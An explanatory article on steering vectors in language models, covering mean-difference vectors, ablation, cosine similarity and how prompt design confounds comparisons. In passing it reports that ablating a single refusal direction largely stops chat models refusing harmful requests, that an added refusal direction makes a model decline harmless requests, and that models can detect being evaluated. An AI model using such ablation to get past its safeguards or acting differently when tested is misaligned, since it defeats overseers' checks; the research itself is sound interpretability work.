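# Comparing Model Behaviours with Steering Vectors: Mean Differences, Cosine Similarity and Transfer

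## Steering vectors and the comparison they are used for

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that is associated with a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. Researchers usually compute one from two sets of example texts, one with the behaviour and one without. They run the model on both sets, average its internal state over each, and subtract the average for the texts without the behaviour from the average for the texts with it. Adding this vector to the model's internal state while it writes tends to make the behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it tends to make the behaviour rarer.

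Steering vectors started out as a way to control models, but researchers now also use them as evidence about how a model works inside. For example, they can measure the angle between a vector for lying and a vector for flattery. They may interpret a small angle as a sign that the same mechanism produces both behaviours, and a wide angle as a sign of separate mechanisms. Whether the angle supports either interpretation depends on how the researchers chose the texts, how they averaged the activations, and what the rest of the model does with the directions they found.

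### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering work, the list has 1,600 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's list instead of replacing it. Researchers therefore call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to predict the next token.

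An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token position while processing text. Networks also have activations inside their layers, but steering work mostly uses those from the residual stream. A model with 32 layers that reads 100 tokens has 3,200 residual stream activations, so a researcher has to choose which to use. The token position determines how much of the text the model has read, and the layer determines how much processing it has done. Early layers tend to hold grammar and local meaning, while later ones tend to hold more abstract content.

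A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. Work on word vectors in the 2010s found that such differences can carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models store many of their concepts as directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, in which some features correspond roughly to directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all do, and calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Steering requires only the weak version, but the behaviour being steered must be one of the features that correspond roughly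 to a direction.

### Steering and ablation

To steer a model is to add a multiple of a vector to its activations while it generates text. If $h$ is an activation and $v$ the steering vector, the model continues its computation from

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, take $h = (2, 1)$, $v = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 2$. The steered activation is $(8, 9)$.

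Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of prompts can yield a working vector. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the difference to turn hostile text affectionate. A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions on that topic from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought this and related techniques into one programme and distinguished reading a concept from the activations from controlling the model with it. They pointed out that reading alone gives evidence only of a correlation.

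A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs and tested the resulting vectors on seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 Chat models. (Nina Panickssery has also published as Nina Rimsky, and many later papers cite the work as Rimsky et al., 2024.) The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the last token, the letter of the answer. The size of the effect varied a good deal between behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer slightly, from 0.63 to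 0.60.

Ablation is the opposite test. It removes from an activation whatever component lies along the vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

Here $h \cdot v$ is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. In the toy model, $h \cdot v = 2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$ and $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 25$, so ablation subtracts $0.4v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $v$. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the same multiple of $v$ from every activation, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along $v$.

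Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used both operations on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each they found one direction whose ablation largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. (Google's Gemma 7B, with the direction added, declined to list the health benefits of yoga.)

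Adding a vector tests whether its direction is enough to cause a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the model relies on that direction to produce the behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) sets out both tests and applies them to two small models. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals unrelated to safety, such as those caused by an instruction to turn down every request.

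In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) use models that mark each step of a solution with a heading, such as one for reasoning or one for running code. Their vector is the mean activation at reasoning headings minus the mean at tool headings, so it points away from tool use. Adding it cut the average number of tool calls that Mistral-7B made on a maths problem from 3.90 to 0.56, and ablating it had the opposite effect, as it should, raising the number to 4.82. Subtracting in the other order would have made the vector point towards tool use and reversed the sign of its cosine similarity with any other vector.

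### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how far two vectors agree is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors $v = (3, 4)$ and $w = (4, 3)$ both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 0 for $v$ and $u = (4, -3)$, and −1 for $v$ and $(-3, -4)$. It is 1 for $v$ and $(30, 40)$, because dividing by the lengths removes their effect. The same formula applies to vectors of 1,600 numbers.

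The square of the cosine is a better guide to how much two vectors overlap than the cosine itself, because it gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. That share is 64% at a cosine of 0.8, 25% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.1. People tend to read the cosine itself as a percentage of overlap, which overstates the overlap. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and a cosine of 0.1 is an angle of about 84 degrees.

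Early work used cosine similarity to compare vectors for the same behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used it to measure how much a vector changes between layers, and found that the cosine is lower the further apart the layers are. They also used it to test whether Llama 2 keeps the same directions after chat training. Comparing vectors for different behaviours is a small extension of this method.

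### From an angle to a mechanism

To compare categories of a behaviour, a researcher computes one vector per category and the cosine similarity between each pair. The researcher takes a high cosine, such as 0.8, to mean that the categories share a mechanism, so that the same internal computation produces them, and a low one, such as 0.1, to mean that their mechanisms differ. Refusal suits this comparison because a model may turn down a request for different reasons, such as that it is harmful, that the model lacks information, or that it asks for something a text program can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for eleven such categories. Typical cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6, and they concluded that the categories correspond to distinct directions.

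*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement: agreeing with a user who is right, and agreeing with a user who is wrong even though the model knows the correct answer. The two can look identical in the model's text. The cosine between their directions was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose again from layer 30. The direction for praising the user had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. The cosine between two behaviours therefore depends on the layer where it is measured, and a researcher who looked only at layer 5 would have reported one mechanism for agreement where layer 25 suggests two.

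The usual reading often goes without saying, but an appendix to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) has half of it in print: cosines well below 1 "mean genuinely different directions". As geometry that is hard to dispute. The remark, though, concerns five methods for finding a direction for a single behaviour, such as deception. If two of those methods return different directions, nobody would conclude that the model has two mechanisms for deception. Getting from directions to mechanisms takes further steps, and they come to three separate inferences:

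1. The vector captures the behaviour and nothing else.
2. The cosine reflects a relation inside the model, and not one in the example texts or in the way the researcher estimated the vectors.
3. The geometric relation predicts what the model does.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose a researcher builds vectors for flattery and for risk-taking from multiple-choice questions, and in both sets the answer showing the behaviour is mostly B. Both vectors will then contain a component that favours the letter B. The cosine between them will be high, and will stay high on new questions of the same kind. Steering with either vector will also make the model answer B more often. The relation is real and predicts what the model does, but it comes from the answer letter and has nothing to do with flattery or risk-taking.

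In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) took the obvious precaution of balancing the letters across 40 sets of questions. On many of the sets, how well steering worked still depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was A or B, or Yes or No. They concluded that a vector may often fail to correspond to the intended concept. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured how the model responds to the vector and did not analyse the vector itself, but it does show that balanced examples do not guarantee a vector that represents only the intended behaviour.

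Even with well-chosen texts, a cosine can understate or overstate the similarity between two emotions. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.60 between the directions for anger and surprise in a speech model. Two directions for anger, computed from separate halves of the ten speakers, had a cosine of only 0.65 with each other, so 0.60 is close to the highest similarity that two directions could show on that scale. The cosine overstated similarity when every vector was computed from all ten speakers, because roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices.

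The way the vectors are constructed can do this even without shared examples. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 copies of one model, each fine-tuned (trained further) to show a different trait. It defines each trait's direction as the shift in activations from the original model to the fine-tuned copy. All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even between traits that looked like opposites in the models' behaviour. The main cause was a shift common to all the fine-tuned copies, which made up about half the length of every vector. The 0.84 therefore partly reflects the fact that both copies were fine-tuned, and not only any mechanism the two traits share.

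The third inference can fail even when the vectors are clean and the measurements are exact. Vennemeyer and colleagues make this point about their own cosines: "Geometric separability alone does not imply functional independence". So they steered with each direction separately, and found that each mostly changed its own behaviour and had little effect on the others. Geometry and behaviour also matched in the speech model. Steering succeeded for sadness, whose direction was well separated from the rest, but failed for anger and happiness, whose directions were each barely distinguishable from that of surprise.

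In other cases, cosine similarity has been misleading because vectors with different directions had similar effects. The eleven refusal vectors of Joad and colleagues changed how often the model refused by nearly the same amount. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* studies models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It describes two directions for this change that have a cosine similarity of only 0.04, yet their effects converged later in the model. It also reports signs that the two directions share a component relevant to misalignment.

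The toy vectors show how this can happen. A cosine compares directions at one layer, while the behaviour depends on how later layers respond to the activation. If a later layer responds only to the first of the two numbers, $v = (3, 4)$ and $u = (4, -3)$ move it in the same direction, by 3 and by 4, even though they are perpendicular. If it responds instead to the first number minus the second, $v$ moves it by −1 and $w = (4, 3)$ moves it by +1, so their effects are opposite even though their cosine is 0.96.

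## Choosing the prompts that define each vector

A mean-difference vector contains every average difference between its two sets of texts, including those the researcher did not intend. If the flattering texts are also longer and more formal than the reference texts, the vector mixes flattery with length and formality, and the subtraction does not separate them. Whether a vector captures only the intended behaviour therefore depends largely on the prompts.

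The arithmetic is simple if activations behave as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. Suppose that an activation is a sum of directions, one for each property of the text, with each direction multiplied by the strength of its property. The mean-difference vector is then

$$v = \Delta_b\, d_b + \Delta_s\, d_s + \cdots$$

Here $d_b$ is the direction for the behaviour, $d_s$ is the direction for some feature of style, and each $\Delta$ is the difference in that property's average strength between the two sets. A property cancels out only if its average strength is the same in both sets, but it can still vary a great deal from one text to the next.

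Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests and unanswerable questions through the same mechanism. In a toy model with three numbers per activation, let the first stand for formality, the second for harm and the third for missing information. The reference set consists of casual chat messages, with mean activation $(1, 1, 1)$. The harmful requests and the unanswerable questions come from two formally written test sets, with means $(3, 2, 1)$ and $(3, 1, 2)$. Subtracting the reference mean gives the vectors $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$. Both have length $\sqrt{5}$ and their dot product is 4, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. This similarity comes entirely from formality, so it is not evidence of a shared mechanism. If the reference texts were also formal, with mean $(3, 1, 1)$, the vectors would be $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and their cosine similarity would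 be 0.

Style can also hide a similarity. Suppose the researcher computes two vectors for the same behaviour, using a different style of prompt for each, and gets $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 2, 1)$. The first two components represent the two styles, and the third represents the behaviour. The cosine similarity is only 0.2, although the behaviour component is the same in both vectors.

### Five designs

The most tightly controlled design in common use, which Panickssery and colleagues chose for Llama 2, pairs two copies of the same question with opposite answers filled in. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for yes and B for no. The two prompts have the same topic, length and wording up to the last token, so the obvious confound is the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter,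 but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. Balancing the letters averages them out of the vector, but Tan and colleagues still found a letter bias in steering, and its direction depended on the behaviour. Their corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while their self-awareness vector worked better when the matching answer was A, so no single correction for the letter would fix both.

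Differences between last tokens also matter outside multiple-choice questions. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared true and false sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and took the activation at the full stop. That token is the same in both sentences, so only the model's computation can produce a difference there. When he left out the full stop, the last tokens were different words, and the resulting direction separated true from false sentences slightly better than chance at the model's input, before any layer had run. Its average AUROC there over six models, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.534 instead of the expected 0.500.

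A looser design uses different prompts for the two sets. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues comes from harmful and harmless requests, such as a request for help with a burglary and a request for a packing list. The model then processes realistic requests without a prewritten answer. But such requests can differ in topic, length, tone and vocabulary, and every average difference goes into the vector. Paired prompts can also differ in more than the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair for formality, in which one prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance and the other asks the model to text a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts also differ in medium and recipient.

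Researchers can keep the question fixed and change the instruction around it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) puts each prompt into a shared template twice, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed, and averages over about 50 pairs per behaviour. This removes the topic of the question but not the wording of the instruction, which differs between the two sides.

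Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how large that remainder can be for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually look for this ability with a mean-difference vector between prompts framed as a test and prompts framed as ordinary use, but the method has no rule for wording the frames. Noël wrote six frames of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same tasks in every pair. Vectors computed from the same pair of frames on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while vectors from different pairs averaged 0.37. About 27% of the variance in direction was common to all the frames, 40% was specific to the wording of the test frame, and 32% was specific to the wording of the ordinary-use frame.

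The wording also changed the sign of the correlation between model size and the score for evaluation awareness. Across four sizes of the same model, one pair of frames gave a correlation of +0.94 and another gave −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and Noël's frames reproduced both results.

The near-perfect agreement within a pair of frames is a reason for caution, because a vector can be extremely stable when the researcher has only measured the effect of one sentence of instructions very precisely. The same two frames surround every task, so adding more tasks does not average out the effects of their wording, and a single task was enough to recover a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the full vector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs that share a task and match in style, length and topic, and concludes that its direction is unlikely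 to capture unrelated features. Noël's result makes that conclusion hard to accept unless the wording of the frames also varied enough across the 16 pairs for its effects to average out.

Another option is to let the model produce the texts and have a judge, usually a second language model, sort them. A researcher might ask a model several hundred questions, sample ten answers to each, and have the judge mark the answers that flatter the user. The remaining answers serve as the reference texts. Unlike a letter typed in by a researcher, these texts show what the model really does. However, the behaviour is rarely spread evenly over the questions. If most of the flattery comes in answers about users' poems and almost none in answers about tax, the vector also points from tax towards poetry. Keeping only questions that produced both kinds of answer, and weighting the two kinds equally within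 each question, removes the difference in topic. Differences in length or enthusiasm remain, and if the judge tends to mistake enthusiasm for flattery, the vector will include that error.

### Synthetic stories

The newest design, which uses stories written by a language model, comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, used it to find directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the method for two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. For each emotion, a language model wrote nine short stories in which characters feel the emotion but the text never names it. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those stories. They then found the main directions of variation in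 the activations from 40 neutral stories and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

Forbidding the emotion's name in the stories keeps the vector from just detecting that word. The vector could still pick up topic if stories about grief tend to take place in hospitals and stories about joy at weddings. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) controls for this by having the story writer cover the same 25 topics for each of 23 emotions, with five stories per topic, so that the topics average out. It also skips the first 50 tokens of each text to reduce the influence of the prompt's format, and subtracts the mean over all 23 emotions.

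The choice of model to write the stories also matters. Van der Ben and colleagues had each of their two models write a full set, then computed vectors in both models from both sets. They compared the main dimensions of the vectors with human ratings of emotion words. For valence, how pleasant an emotion is, the two sets gave similar results. In Apertus-8B, at a layer near its peak, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.75. For arousal, how agitated or calm an emotion is, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. Since both models did better on Gemma's stories, the cause is probably the stories themselves rather than a match between a model and its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more signs of arousal, but they did not analyse the texts to check.

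Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, object to comparing each emotion with the average of all the others on a list. Most emotions on such lists are negative, so a vector for calm largely points from unpleasant to pleasant, and changing the list changes its meaning. They also point out that when a model writes the stories for each emotion independently, stories for different emotions can also differ in topic and tone, and that removing the neutral directions only partly fixes this.

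Scherbakov and colleagues pair each concept with a named opposite. A language model writes a setup, then writes two stories from it with the same characters and course of events, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. In the pair for reward hacking, for example, one agent works earnestly towards the intended goal while another finds ways to collect the credit without reaching it. The only human input for each pair is a description like this, one or two sentences long. They produced 1,000 stories per side for 1,036 pairs of concepts, spread evenly over five languages, ten genres and two story-writing models, for about $500 in total.

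Matched stories share the same topic, characters, genre, language and approximate length. They can still differ in whatever vocabulary the writing model associates with each concept, and the resulting vector depends on the chosen opposite. Contrasting calm with anxious gives a different direction from contrasting calm with angry, so two concepts may look more or less alike depending on which opposites the researcher chose.

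### How much prompt style changes a vector

Noël varied the frames for a single concept, while Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied prompt style for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. They used the same multiple-choice questions in every style and added one or more of three elements: an answer filled in at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples that encourage or discourage it. Using one, two or all three elements gives seven styles. For corrigibility, the positive instruction tells the model to answer as someone willing to accept changes to its goals.

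The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour in different styles ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They were highest, at 0.61 to 0.86, among the three styles that combined a filled-in answer with an instruction, examples, or both. Among the styles without a filled-in answer, they were only 0.32 to 0.44. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because two vectors from the same style had a cosine above 0.99 with several hundred samples.

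Although the vectors pointed in such different directions, they steered about equally well. Every style moved the model towards the intended behaviour on average, but moved it the wrong way on roughly a third of the test questions. Braun's thesis found that, for many pairs of styles, effectiveness across the 36 behaviours had a correlation above 0.8, so a behaviour that was easy to steer in one style tended to be easy in the other. The agreement was much weaker across individual questions, and vectors with similar average effects succeeded on different ones. At this level, the style that used only worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others.

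Braun and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the position from which the activation is taken. If the answer is already filled in, that position comes after the choice; otherwise, it is where the model is about to choose, so the model has different work to do in each case. Braun's thesis adds that the styles may give different straight-line approximations to a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way. Another possibility, illustrated by the toy example with a cosine of 0.2, is that each vector contains the same behaviour plus a large contribution from its own style of prompt. The published measurements are consistent with both this possibility and Braun's explanations.

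Scherbakov and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They presented each story in five formats:

- the bare story;
- the story after a heading that names both the concept and its opposite;
- the story as a user's message;
- the story as the assistant's reply to a request for a short story;
- the story as the assistant's reply to a request that names both the concept and its opposite.

In Qwen3-8B, the mean cosine similarity between vectors from any two formats, taken over all 1,036 concept pairs, was between 0.92 and 0.97. Results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were similar, with a lowest value of about 0.90. The lowest values somewhat understate the agreement between formats because the model differed too, with one format run through the base model and the other through the chat-trained version.

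The most likely reason for the difference from Braun's result is that the story study used the same heading or request for both stories in a pair. This text contributed nearly the same amount to both means, so the subtraction removed it. The average also covered only story tokens, hundreds of them, and left out the first 50. Braun and colleagues added instructions and examples that pointed in opposite directions on the two sides, so the subtraction preserved the difference, and they read the activation at a single token whose role changed between styles. The studies also used different models and concepts, so this explanation is an inference, but Noël's experiment supports it. He too kept the main text identical, but let the wording around it differ between the two sides, and the cosine fell to 0.37. Averaging over many tokens made little difference in his case, since reading only the last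 token gave 0.35.

Identical text does not cancel perfectly, because how the model processes the story depends on what came before it. In the story study, the small changes that remained between formats were largest in vectors for how a response is produced or presented, such as verbosity against terseness, or working backwards from the goal. Vectors for emotional and moral contrasts, such as comforting against tormenting, hardly changed. Most of the change between formats lay along a few directions common to all the concepts. Format is therefore likely to affect a comparison of verbosity with another habit of presentation more than a comparison of kindness with honesty.

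These results show problems with two common shortcuts for comparing behaviours. One is to compute the vectors from different kinds of prompts. If a flattery vector comes from multiple-choice questions and a deception vector from opposite instructions, a cosine of 0.2 is weak evidence that the behaviours differ, because Braun and colleagues found lower values between vectors for the same behaviour. The other shortcut is to compute both vectors from opposite instructions in the same wording. The shared style can then raise the cosine, as in the first toy example, where style alone gave 0.8.

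Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether their vectors depended on the particular stories. They left out all the stories from one language, genre or writing model, computed the vectors from the rest, and used them to distinguish each concept from its opposite in the omitted stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every test, but the directions still varied between groups. The cosine between a vector from the other groups and a vector from the omitted group alone was about 0.95 for languages, 0.92 for genres and 0.87 for writing models. Vectors from random halves of the stories had a cosine of 0.99, so the drop to 0.87 comes from the change of writing model. For anyone who compares vectors by angle, these cosines matter more than the classification scores.

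These tests use only the synthetic stories, so the team also searched real chats and web pages for passages that scored high on each vector, and had another language model check the results. For every concept and every model, they found at least one passage that clearly showed the concept, and for nearly all concepts they found at least 16. This shows that the vectors pick up something of what their names suggest. They may also pick up other things, since the search looked only at the highest-scoring passages, and Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction.

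### Keeping unwanted differences out

The first remedy is to match the two sides of each pair on everything except the behaviour. This helps because it makes topic, length and tone equal on average across the two sides. The pairing itself does not affect the vector, since shuffling the partners leaves both means unchanged. When writing new pairs is impractical, a researcher can instead select existing texts so that the two sides match. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, started with benchmark questions with a median length of 248 characters and chat requests with a median of 113, then sampled the chats so that the two length distributions matched.

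Devbunova's next step showed that matching on length was not enough. Benchmark questions follow rigid templates, such as a question with four lettered options, and chat requests do not. If every test prompt has the template and no ordinary prompt does, no amount of such data will separate the template from the property of being a test. The remedy is to include each style on both sides of the comparison. She had a language model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue test as conversational test prompts. She then trained two probes to tell test from ordinary use in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. She trained one only on benchmark questions and chats, and the other on all four kinds of text. The table gives the share of each kind that each probe classified as a test.

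| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Chat requests | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of text | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the template. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone without the template had almost no effect on it, so formality was not the cue. The second row is less impressive than it looks because that probe had trained on examples of all four kinds and may partly have learned to recognise the four sources, while the first had never seen a rewritten chat. Trained classifiers can also exploit cues that a difference of means would weight differently, so the percentages may not carry over to steering vectors. Balancing style across the two sets still works for a mean difference, because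 if half of each set is formal and half is casual, formality has the same average in both and drops out.

Crossing the styles also makes it possible to compute a separate vector within each style and compare them before averaging. Vicidomini did this for truth and negation, following a design by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024). He sorted statements into four groups (affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false) and computed one truth vector from the affirmative statements and another from the negated ones:

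$$t_A = \mu_{AT} - \mu_{AF}, \qquad t_N = \mu_{NT} - \mu_{NF},$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean activation of one group. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. A direction for truth learned from affirmative statements ranked new affirmative statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981, and ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.079.

The sum $t_A + t_N$ keeps what the two vectors share and works as a general truth direction, with an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The difference $t_A - t_N$ keeps the part that reverses under negation. If the two vectors have equal length, the share of each one's squared length that lies along the general direction is $(1 + \cos(t_A, t_N))/2$, which here is 29%. Pooling all the statements from the start would have produced the general direction without showing how small a part of each vector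 it is. The relative size of the two parts also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7 the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%, but that by the middle layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

The last remedy is to build a vector for a specific suspected confound. In the toy refusal example, neutral formal texts minus neutral casual texts would give $(2, 0, 0)$. Its cosine with the supposed vector for harmful requests, $(2, 1, 0)$, is 0.89, so the supposed harmful-request vector mostly measures formality. Ablating the formality direction from both refusal vectors leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and the cosine between them falls from 0.8 to 0.

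*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) applies the idea to steering against social bias. The usual test asks ambiguous questions about people from different groups, and the right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A vector that makes a model decline to choose more often will therefore improve the score even if it doesn't reduce bias. The study designs a separate direction that controls whether the model gives an answer at all, so that researchers can tell the two effects apart. Noël used a related control and found that a direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores for evaluation awareness.

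Ablating a confound works only if the behaviour does not depend on it. In many settings, politeness consists partly of formal language, so removing formality from a politeness vector also removes some of the politeness. Any cosine similarity computed afterwards describes a narrower behaviour than the one the researcher meant to compare.

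## Computing a mean-difference vector, and what it assumes

Once the texts are ready, computing the vector takes only a few lines of code. The researcher must also choose a layer and token position, and the vector represents the intended behaviour only under several assumptions.

### The algorithm

1. Run the model on every text in both sets.
2. For each text, record the residual stream activation at one chosen layer, either at a single token (usually the last) or averaged over many tokens, such as the model's whole response.
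3. Average these activations over the behaviour set and, separately, over the reference set.
4. Subtract the reference mean from the behaviour mean.
5. If a vector of standard length is useful, divide the result by its length.

Braun computed a vector for preferring small rewards now to larger ones later. One question offered the model $10 at once or $100 after a week. He appended the letter for the $10 answer to one copy and the letter for the $100 answer to another. He then ran Llama 2 7B Chat on both copies and recorded the activation at the answer letter in layer 13 of 32. He repeated this for 250 questions and averaged the results into one vector of 4,096 numbers.

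Some researchers subtract within each pair and then average the differences, while others average each set first. If $a_i$ are the activations for the behaviour texts and $b_i$ those for an equal number of reference texts, the two procedures give the same vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - b_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i.$$

In a toy model, suppose the behaviour texts have activations $(4, 5)$ and $(6, 1)$, and the reference texts have $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$. The paired differences are $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -3)$, and their mean is $(3, 0)$. The set means are $(5, 3)$ and $(2, 3)$, which also differ by $(3, 0)$. Swapping the two reference texts changes the paired differences to $(1, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$, but their mean is still $(3, 0)$.

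An optional last step is to scale the vector at each layer to length 1, as *Selective Steering* (2026) does. This makes steering strengths easier to compare and doesn't affect cosine similarity. The original length is still worth recording, because it shrinks when the direction varies across examples.

### Choosing the layer and the position

The most direct way to choose a layer is to steer at each one and see where it works best. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, did this for honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They tried many combinations of layer and strength and kept the one with the highest score for the trait, provided that the text stayed at least 90% as coherent as the model's normal output. Without such a limit, the highest-scoring settings can make the text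 incoherent. Steering worked best around layer 26 for honesty and at layer 29 for compassion. Picking the layers where the two sets of activations separate best takes less compute, because it requires no steering.

The best layer for one behaviour may therefore not be the best for another, but a comparison needs a common layer. A vector from layer 26 and one from layer 29 have the same number of entries, so their cosine can be computed, but it mixes the difference between the behaviours with the difference between the layers. Panickssery and colleagues found that even vectors for the same behaviour diverge as the layers get further apart. The researcher should choose one layer before looking at any cosines, or report the cosine at every layer, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for their two kinds of agreement.

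The same applies to the token position. The activation at the end of a prompt reflects how the model has interpreted the request and what it is about to write, while an average over the response reflects the writing itself. Herbster and colleagues averaged over each response. In their honesty scenarios, the model is told in its instructions that it made a particular mistake earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The model writes a response to both an honest and a dishonest version of each scenario. The two versions differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

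### Four assumptions

The subtraction returns a vector for any two piles of text, including random ones. For the vector to represent a behaviour, four things have to be true:

- the behaviour shifts the activation of every example in roughly the same way;
- all other differences between the sets average out;
- the activation at the chosen position reflects the behaviour;
- one direction is enough to describe it.

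The toy differences $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -3)$ lack a common shift, and each has a cosine of only 0.71 with their mean, $(3, 0)$. Whether that matters depends on what the second number represents. If it represents the answer letter, with A showing the behaviour in one pair and B in the other, then averaging has removed a confound and $(3, 0)$ is the vector the researcher wanted. But if praise for a user's work raises the second number and praise for the user's character lowers it, then averaging has removed a real part of how the model represents flattery, and the vector describes neither kind well. It would also have a cosine of 1 with the vector for another behaviour whose differences were all $(3, 0)$, although no example of flattery moves the activation that way.

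Whether other differences average out depends mostly on the prompts. Matching and balancing them can make the expected difference in topic or tone zero, but some difference will remain in any finite sample.

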